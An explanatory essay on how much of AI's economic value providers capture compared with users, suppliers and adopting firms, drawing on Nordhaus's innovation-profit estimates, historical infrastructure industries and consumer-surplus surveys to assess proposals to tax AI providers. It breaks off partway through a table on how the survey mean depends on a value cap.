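# Who captures the economic value of AI, and what that means for taxing AI providers

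## The argument and the concepts it rests on

Proposals to tax artificial intelligence (AI) providers aim to give the public a share of the wealth that AI creates. AI providers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that sell access to AI models or to products built on their own models. In the United States, taxing them has drawn interest from both parties. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such taxes, names President Donald Trump and Senator Josh Hawley on the right and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna on the left. Current bills include a tax on AI use, described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and a levy that companies would pay in shares, reported by the magazine Prospect. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) sorts the options by who would pay, from data-centre operators to employers, and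 argues that the AI boom has so far added little to public revenue.

The question is urgent partly because governments rely heavily on taxing work. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If AI replaces paid work, payroll tax revenue will shrink, and taxing the companies that sell the AI looks like the obvious way to make up the loss. That can work only if those companies keep a good part of the value AI creates, and a number of economists doubt that they do or will.

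### The parties and the terms

Individuals and adopting firms pay AI providers, which build and run models. Providers pay AI suppliers for what they need to do this, such as chips, memory and data centres. Two of the largest suppliers are Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them. Adopting firms are businesses, such as insurers or law firms, that use AI to produce something else. Their workers and customers may each gain or lose when these firms take up AI. Households own the shares, earn the wages and buy the goods, so every gain reaches some household in some form. A few companies have two of these roles. Google sells models but also designs its own AI chips and rents out data centres, so a tax on its profits covers more than its earnings as a provider.

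The value that AI creates is what it is worth to its users minus the cost of the resources that go into providing it. Write V for what a year's use is worth to a buyer, P for the price and C for the provider's cost. Then

V − C = (V − P) + (P − C)

The provider captures P − C, and the buyer keeps V − P. When the buyer is a person, economists call V − P consumer surplus, the difference between the most that person would pay and the actual price. For a given amount of use, a change in price only shifts value between the provider and the buyer. Competition among providers pushes P down towards C, which shifts value to the buyer.

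A government cannot take all of P − C without deterring investment, because investors need some of it. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and investors could earn 8% a year on something equally risky. The first $8 million of yearly profit is the normal return, the minimum they need to build it. If the data centre earns $11 million, the other $3 million is economic rent. A 50% tax on rent leaves investors $9.5 million, so the project still goes ahead, whereas a 50% tax on all profit leaves $5.5 million, so they put their money elsewhere. Rent is therefore attractive to tax, but hard to recognise in a risky industry. If investors back ten AI companies in the hope that one will succeed, part of the winner's profit has to cover the nine failures. That part looks like rent afterwards, but it was part of the normal return they needed when they decided to invest.

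A tax base is what a government taxes, such as profits, sales, wages or spending. Revenue is the tax rate times the base, and the base usually shrinks as the rate rises, because people do less of what costs them more. A token tax has an unusual base, since it is charged on tokens, the small pieces of text or data that a model processes. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, told Bloomberg Government that even defining a token is hard.

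The incidence of a tax is who ends up poorer because of it, regardless of who sends the money to the government. American employers pay a payroll tax on their workers' wages, but Michel points out in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that economists generally assume the workers bear nearly all of it through lower pay. The burden of a tax on AI providers may likewise fall on someone else.

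### Four premises and a conclusion

The case against relying on providers for revenue runs as follows.

1. Most of the value that AI creates goes to parties other than AI providers.
2. Competition among providers will keep it so.
3. A tax on providers either reaches only what they keep or passes on to users in higher prices.
4. What providers keep is small next to public needs.

Therefore taxing providers raises little, and a government that wants a large share of AI's gains must look to other tax bases.

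The first half of the argument comes from people who study industries and the second half from people who study taxes, and the two groups disagree on some points.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue for premises 1 and 2 in *Three theses on AI value capture*. Users might pay a great deal to keep a leading model, but "willingness to pay is not the price". A business can switch providers by changing a setting in its software, whereas a person who leaves Facebook loses touch with the friends who use it. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, also limit what the leading providers can charge. By contrast, the providers' suppliers face little competition. Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that most of the gain will go to chip and memory makers, users and adopting firms rather than to the providers. Their paper is about industrial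 strategy for Europe and other middle powers, and it does not discuss taxes on providers.

People who buy into AI companies at today's valuations are betting instead that the companies will keep much of the value of AI. The half share that Sanders wants in the largest AI companies is worth about $7 trillion, according to an essay at the LPE Project, a site on law and political economy. Share prices largely reflect expected profits, so that valuation makes sense only if the companies eventually earn very large profits.

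Gordon and Patel make the tax half of the argument most fully in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. They expect the cost of a token tax to spread across the economy, because firms use AI to make other things. They think a tax on windfall profits would do less harm, because investors would have invested even without the unexpected gain. But they warn that the present tax system is poor at capturing such profits and that a government might wait years for substantial revenue. They also think no AI tax now under discussion would do much about the national debt. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that the CBO projects US federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% over three decades, and that the faster growth AI might bring would lower the final figure by only 39 to 49 percentage points.

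Unlike Garicano and Saa-Requejo, Gordon and Patel expect the gains to go largely to owners of capital, so they recommend heavier taxes on capital income in general. If the gains go mainly to consumers through lower prices, a tax on capital income will miss most of those gains too. Premise 1 is true on either account, since the owners of chip makers and adopting firms are also "parties other than providers", but the two accounts imply different tax bases.

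Premise 4 depends heavily on what the tax revenue is compared with. Michel calls the base for taxes on AI capital "too small and too elastic", meaning it would shrink quickly under a tax, and notes that even a 100% tax on yearly AI spending, which one optimistic forecast puts at $1.4 trillion, would not cover the federal deficit. That is a very hard test, since the whole US corporate tax, at $404 billion, would cover less than a third of such a deficit, and few people conclude that it is not worth collecting. A programme to retrain workers who lose their jobs would cost far less than closing the deficit, and a modest tax might pay for it.

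The conclusion is also only about revenue, so someone can believe that providers keep very little and still want to tax AI. Ramzanali wants taxes for other purposes as well, such as making data centres bear the costs they impose on their neighbours. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026), a technology executive who now researches the economics of AI, accepts outright the first two premises, that the gains pass from AI companies to the firms that use AI and from those firms to consumers. He nevertheless favours a surcharge on each token that businesses use. He argues that a firm that replaces its workers reduces the spending power of other firms' customers but bears only a fraction of the damage itself.

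### One firm's savings

Suppose an insurer saves $100,000 a year (V) by using AI to handle claims, and pays its provider $10,000 (P). The provider spends $9,500 (C) on computing, staff and everything else, and keeps $500. The value created is V − C, or $90,500, and the provider captures just over 0.5% of it.

The insurer is $90,000 better off, but its rivals can buy the same AI, so it has to cut its prices, which gives its customers $60,000 of the gain. Another $10,000 goes to its workers in higher wages, and $20,000 remains as profit. The US federal tax on corporate profits is 21%. Michel cites a Treasury estimate that federal taxes take an average of 17% of labour income.

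| Who gains | Yearly gain | Federal tax on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | $500 | $105 |
| Insurer, as profit | $20,000 | $4,200 |
| Insurer's workers | $10,000 | about $1,700 |
| Insurer's customers | $60,000 | none |

The tax on the insurer's profit brings in forty times as much as the tax on the provider's. Raising the provider's rate would hardly help, because even at 100% the government would get only $500, and the provider would have no reason to keep selling.

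The customers gain the most and pay no tax on the gain. Their money buys more but their incomes are unchanged, so an income tax collects nothing extra from them. A sales tax may not collect more either, because if the customers save $60,000 on insurance and spend it in restaurants, their total spending stays the same.

Suppose the government instead taxes the provider's sales, adding 10% to the $10,000 bill. The tax comes to $1,000, twice the provider's profit, so the provider cannot absorb it and stay in business. It raises the price to $11,000, and the insurer pays because it is still $89,000 ahead. The government collects nearly ten times what the profit tax raised, from the insurer and eventually from the insurer's customers. So "raises little" fairly describes a tax on thin profits, but a tax on sales could raise much more because users would pay it.

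Two complications matter in real cases. First, some of the provider's $9,500 cost is profit for its suppliers, so the value created is larger than $90,500 and chip makers receive part of it. Second, if the $100,000 was the pay of two clerks who find no other work, the government loses about $17,000 in tax at the same average rate, nearly three times the $6,005 it collects from everyone in the table. Much of what looked like new value would then be a transfer from the clerks to the insurer's customers and owners.

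### A chatbot that costs nothing

In the insurer's case there is at least a bill to tax. A man who uses a free chatbot to practise Spanish and understand letters from his landlord, and who would pay $30 a month rather than lose it, gets a consumer surplus of $360 a year. There is no sale or wage to tax, and the provider loses money on him unless it shows him advertisements or he later subscribes. If he drops a paid evening class because the chatbot is good enough, his teacher's taxable income falls, although the man is better off.

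Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* quotes the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who estimate that Americans' surplus from generative AI in 2024 was $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for four large providers. The surplus does not appear in gross domestic product, the standard measure of national output, because most of the benefit goes to users rather than companies.

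A token tax could reach the free chatbot because it applies to use rather than revenue. The provider would then owe tax on a service that earns it nothing, and its easiest response would be to ration or withdraw the free version. A government cannot tax the $360 directly either, because it would have to ask the man what the chatbot is worth to him, and he would have an incentive to understate it.

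It is also unclear whether this is a problem, because the man is a member of the public and already has his share of AI's gains. But the government lacks money to spend on people who gained less than he did or who lost their jobs, and it cannot spend his $360 of benefit on them.

### A small share of a large sum

A tax on AI providers could raise a lot even if they keep only a small fraction of the value AI creates, because the total is very large. Graylin reports that many heads of AI companies and their investors hope to capture roughly all the wages paid for white-collar work, about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. He thinks they will fail, but the American figure can be used as a reference point for how much value AI might one day create.

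If providers kept 0.5% of $9 trillion, roughly as in the insurer's case, their profits would be $45 billion, and a 21% tax would raise about $9.5 billion. If they kept 5%, the tax would raise about $95 billion, close to a quarter of what the CBO expects from all corporate taxes in 2026. If they kept 20%, it would raise $378 billion, nearly as much as the whole corporate tax does now. Premise 1 is true in all three cases, because at least four-fifths of the value goes to others, but the tax raises forty times as much in the third case as in the first.

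*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) presents a formal model of how the share might grow. In the model, AI replaces some workers, while others, such as engineers, are needed to build it. When many companies compete to produce AI, they earn no profit above their costs, so a government that wants to compensate the replaced workers must tax the engineers, whose wages rise faster than the economy grows. When a single company controls AI, the government can tax its monopoly profit. Early on, that profit grows more slowly than the replaced workers' losses, so taxing it cannot restore their former standard of living without another tax. As AI becomes more productive, the profit overtakes the losses, and a tax on it is enough by itself.

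The model has no dates, and it compares perfect competition with monopoly, while the real industry lies somewhere between. It does show that providers' profits can be too small to pay for much in the early years but ample later if competition fails. The argument therefore depends more on premise 2 than on any measurement of what providers keep today.

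## How much of the value earlier innovators kept

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created from 1948 to 2001. This widely quoted figure is based on data for American business outside farming, not on a handful of famous inventions. It is an average, and some industries have kept far more than others.

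### A model of profits from innovation

Nordhaus calls the profits from innovation Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, and counts only economic rent, the part above the normal return. His model starts from a competitive industry. Suppose every firm can make a lamp for $100, so competition holds the price at $100, and then one firm finds a way to make it for $80. If nobody could copy the method, the firm could charge a shade under $100 and keep nearly all of the $20 saving. Usually others can copy some of it, and the firm keeps only a fraction, α, which Nordhaus calls the appropriability ratio. With C₀ for the old cost and C₁ for the new one, the new price is

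P = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁)

If α is 7%, the lamp sells for $81.40. The firm makes $1.40 on each lamp and the buyer saves $18.60.

The firm's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals imitate the method and better lamps appear. Nordhaus assumes a constant rate of decline, λ, so after t years the firm keeps αe^(−λt) of the saving. If λ is 20% a year, the firm loses half of its share in three and a half years and about 86% in ten. The saving lasts because nobody goes back to the expensive method, and buyers end up with almost all of it.

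In a real industry improvements keep arriving. If they cut costs at a steady rate h, the profits from all past improvements add up to a steady margin over cost:

μ = αh / (λ − h)

With α at 7%, λ at 20% and costs falling by 1.3% a year, the margin is only about 0.5%.

### Estimating the first-year share

Nobody can observe α directly, but it may be possible to infer it from profit margins using the margin equation. When productivity grows quickly, margins widen if companies keep much of what they save, because prices fall more slowly than costs. Margins hardly move if companies pass the savings on.

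Nordhaus took both series from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. His measure of productivity is multifactor productivity, the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not account for. His margin is the income of the owners of capital divided by total costs. He then fitted the equation

margin = γ₀ + γ₁ × productivity growth + error

The constant γ₀ absorbs the ordinary return on capital, which companies earn whether or not productivity is growing. The coefficient γ₁ measures how much wider the margin is when productivity grows faster. In one version with yearly data it is 0.391, so one extra percentage point of productivity growth went with a margin 0.39 points wider. Because the margin is roughly αh/λ when h is small, multiplying γ₁ by λ gives the first-year share: 0.391 × 0.20 = 7.8%. (The working paper prints a different formula for this step, apparently a slip, but the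 figures in its table follow this rule.)

Nordhaus ran eight versions, which gave first-year shares between 5.9% and 10.4%, and he took 7% as his central figure. He assumed the 20% decay rate based on how long companies renew their patents. Other estimates ranged from 10% to 25%.

The business cycle complicates these estimates because profits and productivity both rise in a boom for reasons unrelated to innovation. When Nordhaus tried to track the decay of profits from year to year, he got negative decay rates, which he attributed to the cycle. The cycle probably did not inflate his main result, because the versions that use ten-year averages, which smooth out booms, give higher shares than the yearly ones.

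### From 7% to 2.2%

The lifetime share is much lower than the first-year share because the benefit to society outlasts the innovator's profit. Suppose an innovation saves $1 in its first year, and the saving grows with the economy at a rate g. At a discount rate r, the saving is worth 1/(r − g) today. The innovator's part also decays at the rate λ, so it is worth α/(r − g + λ). Dividing the second amount by the first gives the innovator's share of the total:

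share = α(r − g) / (r − g + λ)

Nordhaus uses a discount rate of 10% and growth of 3%. With α at 7% and λ at 20%, the formula gives 1.8%, not the 2.2% he reports. He does not print his formula, but his eight estimates of α average 8.3%, which gives 2.2%, so he may have used the average and rounded it down in the text. With α at 8.3%, society gains $14.29 in present value per dollar of first-year saving, and the innovator keeps 31 cents of it.

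If α stays at 8.3%, a faster decay of profits lowers the share innovators kept. But the data mainly determine the ratio of α to λ, so if profits decay faster, the first-year share must have been higher to produce the margins that companies actually earned. The last two columns below use the average of Nordhaus's estimates of α at each decay rate.

| Yearly decay of profits | Lifetime share if α stays at 8.3% | α re-estimated | Lifetime share with re-estimated α |
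|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 1.2% | 17.4% | 2.6% |

So the uncertain decay rate matters less than it first appears. Nordhaus's own range for the lifetime share is 1.3% to 3.3%.

The discount rate matters more. With α at 8.3% and decay at 20%, the innovator's share is 3.1% at a discount rate of 15%, 1.4% at 7% and 0.8% at 5%. At 3.5%, a rate the British government uses for public projects, it is 0.2%. A low rate gives more weight to distant decades, when users still benefit but the innovator earns almost nothing. At any discount rate, the share cannot exceed the first-year 8.3%.

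The yearly flow of profit matters more to a tax authority than the present value, and it is also small. Nordhaus estimates that Schumpeterian profits are between 0.4% and 0.7% of business output, and average 3.8% of corporate profits. The rest of corporate profit is the normal return on capital and rent from other sources, such as monopolies unrelated to innovation.

### Doubts about the figure

Nordhaus notes that industries differ widely. Drug companies appear to keep a substantial part of a new medicine's value while the patent lasts, and sometimes afterwards. Farming productivity has grown very fast, but neither farmers nor farm equipment makers have become especially profitable. An industry with strong patents or few rivals could keep several times the average share without contradicting the estimate.

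His "innovators" also include firms that adopt new technology, not only those that invent it. The margin covers all non-farm business together, so the 2.2% includes any extra profit a retailer earns by using a new computer system. The estimate therefore weakens the case for taxing either adopting firms or AI providers. It suggests that competition would soon take away most of the $20,000 that the insurer in the earlier example kept as profit.

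Multifactor productivity is a residual, so it includes whatever the statistics on labour and capital miss. Some of it comes from knowledge that nobody sells, such as better weather forecasts, which Nordhaus counts among the innovations whose benefits nobody can appropriate. Some people also innovate for reasons other than profit. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004), a reaction to Nordhaus's paper, describes fame as a partial substitute for money. Because the total includes unsold knowledge and innovations not made for profit, companies that sought to profit from their inventions probably kept more than 2.2% of the value of those inventions. But the total may also be too small, because price statistics often miss the benefits of new products.

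The constant γ₀ creates a less obvious weakness. If a company earns a high, steady profit from an old innovation, that profit does not move with current productivity growth, so the method counts it as part of the ordinary return. The estimate is therefore least able to detect the kind of lasting dominance that investors in AI hope for.

Arnold Kling, writing at Econlib (2004), was not sure the 2.2% estimate should surprise anyone. He reasoned that corporate profits were only 10% or 15% of GDP and that much of this was the return on ordinary plant and equipment, which left little for innovation. He doubted that the 2.2% should be treated as exact and thought a range would be better. His arithmetic is a useful check because it needs no model, but it limits only the average. A few companies can earn enormous profits while the economy-wide total stays modest.

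Nordhaus used his estimate to judge the late-1990s boom in technology shares. Share values rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which he found was justified only if the companies would keep at least half of the value they created. If they kept 7%, the rise should have been about $410 billion. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, a revision of the paper, named the investors' mistake after the alchemist, whose discovery of how to make gold would drive down its price. The crash supported his judgment for the sector as a whole, but his data stop in 2001, before the largest internet companies earned most of their profits.

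### What later studies of social returns add

Later research has concentrated on how large the total benefit of innovation is. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, ask what would happen if a country stopped innovating for one year and then carried on with the same projects. It would save one year's spending on research and development (R&D), and it would reach every later level of income a year late. The benefit per dollar of R&D is then

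(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the growth of income per person, r the discount rate and x/y the share of GDP spent on R&D. For the United States they use growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and an R&D share of 2.7%, which gives $13.30 of benefit for each dollar spent.

This estimate assumes that R&D causes all growth in income per person and that its benefits arrive immediately. If the benefits take twenty years to arrive, the return drops to $4.90. If companies must buy new equipment to use new ideas, and the cost of that equipment counts too, the return drops to $4.00. In the published version, Jones and Summers (2022) conclude that an average return below $4 is hard to find even under very conservative assumptions, and that counting better health or benefits abroad could raise it above $20.

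These figures help to explain why estimates of the innovator's share differ so widely, though they don't show who receives the benefit. If innovators only just recover their costs, they get 7.5% of the benefit when each $1 of cost produces $13.30 of benefit, and 25% when it produces $4. In both cases their economic rent is zero, so Nordhaus would record no Schumpeterian profit, although the companies' accounts might show a sizeable profit. A tax on all corporate profit can therefore have a larger base than the 2.2% suggests, but part of that base is normal return.

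Jones and Summers also review a study by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, who used changes in tax incentives to isolate the effects of R&D. Bloom and his colleagues estimated a private return of 21% and a social return of 55%, which would mean that the company doing the research keeps almost two-fifths of the benefit. But their private return includes the normal return, and their social return counts only spillovers to other firms within the boundaries they chose, so the company's share of the full benefit could be much smaller.

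### Why general-purpose technologies spill over

Economists call electricity and computers general-purpose technologies because most of the economy uses them, they keep improving and they prompt further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, set out a theory that gives a reason to expect the makers of such technologies to keep less of the value than other innovators do. Its central idea is innovational complementarity, which means that when the general technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive.

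The electric motor is a good example. In a steam-powered factory, belts carried power from one big engine to the machines, so each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Once every machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the floor to suit the work, and eventually they built assembly lines. The productivity gain required both the motor and the new layout. The power company had no part in designing the layout, and it charged by the kilowatt-hour no matter how well the layout worked.

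Under this arrangement, motor makers and factory owners each invest less in innovation than would be best for both. A motor maker deciding how much to spend on a better motor considers its own sales, but not what factories will gain from the layouts the motor makes possible. A factory owner considering a new layout ignores that more demand for motors will encourage better ones, which other factories will use too. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that when the two sides deal only at arm's length, the result is "too little, too late" innovation in both.

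The maker cannot solve this simply by charging more. If the power company took the whole gain from a new factory layout, no factory owner would bother to design one. Some of the value of a general-purpose technology exists only because users expect to keep part of it.

### Railways, electricity, fibre and airlines

The most careful estimate of this kind is for American railways. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, estimate that US productivity in 1890 would have been 26.7% lower without them, a loss of $3.2 billion a year. Most earlier studies counted mainly savings on transport. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also count the gains from the many factories that had been producing too little, for reasons such as scarce credit. An extra dollar spent on materials or labour at these factories yielded more than a dollar of output, and railways let them expand by opening distant markets.

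The railways had cost $8.1 billion, including land. In 1890 they earned $285 million for shareholders and lenders, a return of 3.5%. Adding the $3.2 billion and a $414 million yearly gain in the value of farmland brings the social return to 48%, of which the railways kept 7%. Hornbeck and Rotemberg use an average interest rate of 8% as the cost of capital for manufacturers. By that standard, the railways as a whole earned less than a normal return, so none of the 7% was rent.

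The 7% is sensitive to an assumption about immigration, which is that without railways workers would have gone elsewhere and the country would have had 66% fewer people. With the population held constant, the productivity loss is 5.5% rather than 26.7%. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add the 2.7% that the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated for direct savings on transport, which brings the benefit to roughly $1 billion a year. The railways' $285 million would then be more than a fifth of the total. In the lecture *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, Hornbeck (2025) puts the social return at ten times the private one, which implies a share of about 10%.

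Hornbeck and Rotemberg also differ from Nordhaus on who gained. They measure the $3.2 billion as the difference between what businesses earned and what they paid for their inputs, so much of it may have gone to the owners of those businesses. In Nordhaus's model, nearly all the gain reaches buyers through lower prices. As in the insurer's case, who gains matters a good deal for public revenue.

*Up the Stack* (Narayanan and Kapur, 2026) places railways in a broader pattern. It compares six industries that had to build expensive infrastructure before they could sell anything, and finds that the builders rarely kept much of the value. It cites an estimate that American railway capital returned 15% a year up to 1860, counting indirect returns. Then capacity caught up with demand, competition cut profits and many companies went bankrupt. A study of the industry's first decades would therefore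 have been misleading about how much of the value its owners would eventually keep.

Samuel Insull's group of electric utilities, built in the 1920s, collapsed in 1932 and cost investors over $2 billion, or nearly $50 billion in today's money, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. The power stations kept running, and factories benefited from them for decades.

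Telecoms companies had the same experience with fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. By Narayanan and Kapur's figures, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and shareholders lost about $2 trillion. The cable stayed in the ground, and online shops, streaming services and software companies used it to build their businesses. Telecoms companies tried hard to get a share of the income from those businesses but mostly failed.

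Airlines have earned poor returns for eight decades rather than suffering a single financial crash of this kind. Their net profit margins are typically 2% to 4%, often too low to cover the cost of capital, while businesses of all sorts have gained from cheap travel.

One explanation is the heavy spending itself. Capital Gains' *Capital-Intensity, Value Creation, and Value Capture* points out that while a company is proving that an expensive new kind of equipment works, its rivals can order the same equipment. Once everyone has bought it, no company wants to be the one to cut back. If a shipping line with 2% of the market scraps a vessel, prices rise slightly for everyone, and its competitors get 98% of the benefit.

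### Containers and personal computers

In a 2025 essay in Colossus, Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, compares the shipping container with the personal computer. Both technologies changed the world economy, but their pioneers earned very different rewards.

Malcom McLean's company launched the first container ship in 1956. Containers could move from truck to train to ship without anyone unpacking them, which saved labour and cut the time that ships sat idle in port. By about 1965 the advantages were obvious, and every large shipping line entered the business. Capacity exceeded demand for years, a price war followed, and ships and ports kept getting more expensive. McLean sold his company in 1969. Daniel Ludwig, who bought shares at $8.50 and sold them four years later at $50, is the only outside investor Neumann finds who clearly grew rich from containers. Shipbuilders did well for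 a time, with about $10 billion of orders between 1967 and 1972, until demand collapsed.

The lasting gains went to companies that shipped goods. Cheap freight suited IKEA's flat-packed furniture, and the company grew from a Scandinavian chain into the world's largest furniture retailer. Walmart used the more predictable deliveries to hold less stock. But using containers did not guarantee profit. Neumann also blames containers for the decline of Sears and Woolworth, and North Carolina furniture makers that began importing cheap pieces from China eventually lost their business to their suppliers.

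Personal computers, by contrast, made many founders and investors rich. Neumann's explanation is that the computers took established companies by surprise. IBM and other computer makers ignored them in the 1970s because their customers were not asking for them, so Apple had several years to grow before IBM entered the market in 1981. Apple was the only early rival to survive IBM's entry. With containers, every business that stood to lose planned its response almost at once.

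Neumann thinks AI resembles the shipping container, because everyone saw both coming, and he expects consumers to gain the most. But surprise cannot fully explain why some innovators kept more of the value than others, since it protects a company only until its rivals notice. Even in the personal computer industry, the rewards were uneven. Seagate, a disk drive maker, returned forty times one early investor's money in 1981. Two years later, more than seventy companies were making disk drives, and their share prices collapsed.

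### Builders who kept more

Software companies have done much better than builders of infrastructure, and for longer. Narayanan and Kapur report that business software has had gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct costs of supplying the product, but before research, marketing and administration. They say margins are high because an extra copy costs nothing to make, customers who have built their work around a program find it hard to leave, and the program stays useful for years, which spreads the cost of writing it.

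Two of the six infrastructure industries, cloud computing and chip manufacturing, also avoided the usual thin profits. Cloud companies, which rent out computers in data centres, added services that work only on their own systems, fees for moving data out and contracts that commit customers to a certain level of spending. These made leaving costly, much as it is with business software. TSMC, the chip manufacturer, instead became almost the only company able to make the most advanced chips.

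High margins do not show what share of the total value these companies keep, because nobody has measured how much value software or chips create for others, in the way Hornbeck and Rotemberg did for railways. A software company with a 75% gross margin might still leave its customers with most of the benefit. These exceptions show that a company can keep earning large profits, and so pay large amounts of tax, if customers cannot easily leave or have nowhere else to go. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to try to make it hard for customers to leave.

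### Was it competition or regulation?

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, objects that many of the historical industries were not very competitive. By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage, and most electricity companies had a local monopoly. Monopolists can usually charge as much as customers are willing to pay, but Kshirsagar argues that these companies could not, largely because the law prevented it.

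Railways had to serve all customers at "reasonable and just" rates, which depended on weight and distance, not on how much a farmer would gain from the shipment. State commissions held electricity prices to the cost of supply plus a reasonable return. Kshirsagar adds two limits besides price regulation. Railways and power companies knew little about which customers were prospering, so they could not charge the successful ones more. They also lacked the skills to run farms or factories themselves, and regulators blocked some of the railways' attempts to expand into other businesses.

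There is good evidence that railways could have charged more without driving their customers away. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that doubling the rates in 1890 would have reduced productivity by 8.7%, compared with 26.7% if there had been no railways. More recent history also fits Kshirsagar's argument. *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted*, by Buck, attributes the financial success of American railways today to deregulation in the 1970s and 1980s.

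The dates are a problem for Kshirsagar's argument. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but he says its limits did not take effect until nearly two decades later. The railways' 3.5% return is for 1890, when regulation was still weak, so something else must have kept it low. The most likely causes are competition and overbuilding. Overbuilding also explains the crash in fibre prices, and Neumann's account of containers emphasises a price war rather than price controls. Regulation seems to matter most once an industry has consolidated and competition no longer keeps prices down.

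AI companies face no such price controls, and Kshirsagar thinks the other two limits are weaker as well. A company that runs a model for its customers can see from their usage which applications are becoming popular. Microsoft and Google already sell office software, so they can compete with businesses that pay them for AI. He also doubts that a crash would leave the public with cheap infrastructure, as earlier crashes did, because he estimates that AI chips stay useful for one to three years, while railway track lasts for decades. He sees open-weight models as the main counterweight.

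If he is right, the share that innovators kept in the past is a poor guide to what AI companies will keep once the industry has consolidated. Kshirsagar expects most of the extra profit to go to the large cloud companies that supply model builders with computing power and own stakes in some of them, so a tax aimed only at model builders would miss it.

Governments would also have to decide whether to tax such profits or prevent them. Railway regulators held rates down, which left the money with farmers and manufacturers and gave the Treasury little to tax. Capping AI companies' prices would work the same way, reducing their taxable profits by a dollar for every dollar it saved their customers.

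## What households and businesses gain from AI

Nordhaus had to use profit margins to infer how much value innovators kept. For AI, economists have tried to measure users' gains directly by asking people how much money they would need to give up chatbots for a month. Americans' answers add up to well over $100 billion a year, though the total depends heavily on a minority of users who would refuse almost any offer. There is less evidence on businesses. Most firm-level studies find modest gains so far, and few show who ends up with the money.

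### Paying people to give up chatbots

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each survey respondent whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, for one month from the next morning in exchange for a sum of money. A computer picked each person's sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Someone who refuses $50 values a month of AI at more than $50. One answer does not show exactly how much a person values AI, but the share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve.

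In economics, a person's willingness to accept is the smallest sum they would take to give something up, in this case AI for a month. A subscriber who gives it up also saves the subscription fee, so this sum corresponds to V − P, the value the buyer keeps after paying the price.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the US adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. They kept only people who had used generative AI, which left 1,491 in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. In the March 2026 group, 44% used AI regularly, almost half used it for work and a quarter had a paid subscription, some through an employer.

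To turn yes-or-no answers into an average, they fitted a curve, which can be written as

share who accept $p = 1 / (1 + (m/p)^β)

Here m is the median, the sum that half of users would accept, and β measures how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. To get the mean, plot the share of users who would refuse each offer and take the area under that curve from $0 to $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by twelve gives the yearly total. The number of users comes from a separate survey by Alexander Bick and colleagues, in which the share of adults using generative AI rose from 48% in early 2025 to 56% late that year.

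| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

(One passage of the paper gives the 2025 median as $2.27.) The totals leave out users over 64, which makes them somewhat low.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since repeated the survey. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, on the lab's online tracker, puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion, up 58% in a year. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so all of the growth since then came from new users. At March's average, a total of $183 billion would require about 122 million users.

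### Mean and median

If each of the 115 million users gained the median of $11.40 a month, the total would be about $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $172 billion calculated from the mean. In *What AI is actually worth*, the blogger stevenc81 treats the two totals as rival estimates and thinks the truth is much closer to the lower one.

But multiplying the median by the number of users doesn't give the total value. If nine people value AI at $10 each and a tenth values it at $1,000, together they would lose $1,090 without it, while ten times the median is $100. Calculating the total requires the mean, though the median better describes a typical user. The gap between the two shows how unevenly the gains are spread. Half of American users would give up every AI tool for a month for about the price of lunch, while 12% refused $500. The median value is about $37 a month higher among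 regular users than among infrequent users, but having a college degree makes no clear difference.

The mean is also fragile. The published mean and median imply that β is about 0.41. Whenever β is below 1, refusals fall so slowly as the offer rises that the area under the curve never stops growing, and the mean without a cap would be infinite. The choice of cap therefore decides much of the answer. These figures apply different caps to the same curve:

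| Highest value counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $64 | $89 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |

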